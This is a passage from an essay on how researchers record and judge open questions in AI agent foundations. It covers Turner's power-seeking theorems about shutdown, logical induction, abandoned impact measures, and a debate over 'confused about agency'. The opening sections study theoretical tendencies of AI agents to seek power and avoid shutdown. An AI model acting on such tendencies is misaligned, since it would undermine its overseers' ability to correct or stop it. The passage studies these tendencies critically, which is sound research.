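He then tries the theorem on a new case, in which designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going in. If real agents would behave this way, designers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including in the original argument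 about shutdown.

Later work removes some of the restrictions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner's 2022 sequel, grants that trained agents may not be approximately optimal. It derives the tendency to seek power from a weaker property, which is that changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. Victoria Krakovna (Vika on LessWrong) built on the formalism in a post about trained agents, but limited her result to standard reinforcement learning and did not intend it for language models.

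By October 2024 Turner had a deeper objection, because he had come to reject his papers' assumption that reward is the agent's goal. He was still proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper so it would stop misleading people about what training produces. He had answered a question about optimal agents, but he had wanted to know about the agents people would build. He could leave the first entry closed, but he needed a second one about how the two kinds of agent are related.

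### Logical induction

Mathematicians often feel fairly sure of a conjecture before anyone proves it. Standard probability theory can't describe this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, as if the reasoner had already worked out all the consequences of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

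The algorithm also handles a case that proof-based systems could not. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving, for every statement, that the statement is true if its future self proves it. A logical inductor can hold the weaker belief that a statement is probably true if its future self is confident of it.

In the discussion of Wentworth's account of open problems, one researcher judged that the paper had "nailed the solution to a legitimately important open problem", but had the impression that nobody could use this kind of solution for further progress. Ruby had just quoted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that the achievements that start a research tradition attract a lasting group of followers and leave them plenty of problems to solve. A solution can be complete without attracting followers or giving them more problems to solve.

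Garrabrant's own 2017 attempt to build a decision theory on logical induction ran into the obstacles described earlier, which supports the pessimistic judgement. But others still use the concept when they discuss agents that reason about themselves. Whether logical induction passes the test of purpose therefore depends on its purpose. It succeeded if the purpose was to find out whether such a theory was possible, but it has not yet provided a foundation for decision theory. An author can avoid this ambiguity by writing down the purpose when she opens the entry.

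### Dropping a question

Sometimes the reason for asking a question disappears. Before he worked on power, Turner asked what makes an action a "big deal", so that designers could penalize an AI system for causing large side effects. He decided that an action has a large impact if it changes what people or agents can achieve. A bomb matters when it ruins people's lives, but nobody would care if it went off in an empty desert. He still liked this answer, but by 2022 he called the method based on it pointless for aligning very capable AI.

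In 2024 he explained that he had been worrying about robots that would break vases because they took an instruction to clean the room too literally. AI had since developed through language models, and he found it hard to imagine a robot built on one misunderstanding the request that way. He thought the method might still be useful someday for language-model agents.

Such an entry needs the status "dropped", with the reason and what would make it worth reopening. Otherwise a later reader may assume that the question was answered or was a bad one. Turner's imagined tribute is a quick way to find questions that might be dropped. But his commenter showed that two informed people can disagree about whether the tribute is plausible, so it is worth asking someone who still believes in the work.

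### The dispute over "We are confused about agency"

Some statements of confusion are too broad for any of these tests. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, criticized a common one in *We are confused about agency* (17 February 2026). He argues that people use the title phrase, often with "deeply" or "dangerously" added, to signal membership in the research culture that grew up around MIRI. They usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until somebody has done certain mathematical research.

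Wyeth asks who "we" are when someone says that we don't understand agency. If the word means everyone, the speaker needs to know several literatures well enough to be sure that nobody has the answer. If it means humanity as a whole, some specialists may already understand agency, and the remedy might be education. The speaker could also mean only the agent foundations community, or "just me".

He also doubts that "confused" is the right word, and thinks there is about a 65% chance that the phrase misdescribes what researchers know. Statistics, economics, game theory and other fields share powerful concepts for describing agents, and he expects these to explain most of what needs explaining. He compares agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and a great variety of separate mechanisms.

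Wyeth accepts that researchers have many specific confusions about agency and recommends naming the ones that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for people to be able to read what a powerful learning algorithm knows, or what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He says experienced researchers mostly work this way already. He is glad that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel attack the general problem directly, because they are very good at it.

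One critic replied that the phrase does not mean that researchers lack a theory. They have expected utility maximization, but its anomalies suggest that a much better theory could be found, so researchers should follow the clearest anomalies. The critic imagined physicists before Einstein saying that they were confused about space and time, and being told that many equations already used these concepts to make accurate predictions and that they should focus on confusions relevant to their immediate problems. Physicists who took that advice might have missed relativity.

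Wyeth answered that Einstein seems to have started from a specific problem, which was that observers moving at different steady speeds all measure the same speed of light. He also thought that making AI safe was more like landing on the moon, where people work on one barrier after another. Another commenter replied that some of Einstein's arguments about synchronizing clocks are hard to distinguish from a philosopher's reasoning about time, and that safety research had advanced only about as far as the rocket equation. The speed of light problem supports both sides, because it was narrow and precise, as Wyeth recommends, but mattered because of what it revealed about the whole theory.

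The main disagreement is over whether there is a clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited time, memory and computing power. Wyeth thinks expected utility maximization works quite well for ideal agents, and that bounded agents may need different theories for different aspects of their behavior. If so, an anomaly might only show where one theory stops being useful. The critic conceded that the argument from anomalies relied on such a clean theory existing, and had not previously seen this as the main disagreement.

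A commenter suggested that the missing theory should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the limits on the agent disappear, and that a theory that doesn't is probably wrong. Wyeth pointed out that this describes what a clean theory would have to look like but doesn't show that one exists. Another critic argued that a great simplification is still possible when the details are complicated. A laptop's operating system has to deal with a keyboard, a screen and a network, but its layered design makes it far easier to understand than a heap of machine code. The same critic noted that biologists had a large literature before Darwin, and some of them may have thought that Linnaeus's classification of species had ended their confusion.

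Logical induction gives each side some support. It provides a single, fairly simple standard for reasoning with limited computation, and Wyeth doesn't expect theories like that to cover bounded agents in general. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and researchers have struggled to extend it from beliefs to decisions. A standard that covered both would be much stronger evidence for the critics. Until someone finds one, a researcher can work without settling the crux, because both sides want her to start from something specific. They disagree about whether to choose it for its relevance to safety or for how much it undermines the current theory.

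### Admissions, slogans and hedges

Some commenters defended the phrase "confused about agency" by saying more clearly what it meant. One explained that it meant not knowing how to design an agent with useful, measurable properties. A nuclear engineer, by comparison, can design a power plant and know its energy output, its radiation and the ways it might fail. Wyeth had no objection to this explanation, but said that the original phrase was not a precise way to express it. A reader can see from the comparison with the engineer what is missing and what it would be like to have it.

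Demski and Garrabrant are more exact. They begin with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and an imaginary agent called Alexei who resembles it. Alexei is larger than his environment, stands outside it and affects it only through fixed channels, like someone playing a video game. They feel they understand how Alexei works, but they don't have the same understanding of Emmy, who is part of the world she has to reason about. A reader who disagrees can try to show that the theory for Alexei also works for Emmy, or that it fails even for Alexei.

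Being able to recognize agents does not show that someone understands them. When a commenter gave Wyeth a list of candidates, he had little trouble saying that a dog and Amazon were agents, that evolution was not, and that a thermostat was a very weak agent or none at all. Biologists can similarly say that a bacterium "wants" sugar without understanding agents. Wyeth said that he was more confused about how agents work than about what they are.

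One way to spot a slogan is to ask the speaker which result would make them withdraw it. Someone who says "We don't know how to predict what Emmy will do when she reasons about herself" could name one, but someone who uses "We are confused about agency" to argue for a delay may find that no single result would be enough. The slogan may still be true. One commenter mostly agreed with Wyeth's critics but felt that people sometimes said the phrase in a tone of "giving up".

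A hedge is different because it protects the author from criticism without telling the reader where the claim might be wrong. "I may be confused about this, but the agent clearly wants a clean report" is a hedge because the claim about the agent is as confident as it would be without the opening words. Wyeth's 65% is more useful because readers learn from it that he thinks there is about a one in three chance that the phrase is accurate. He repeated the number when commenters defended the phrase. The imaginary researcher admits that she has no definition of "aim" she trusts. That admission would become a hedge if she then concluded that the agent aims at a clean report.
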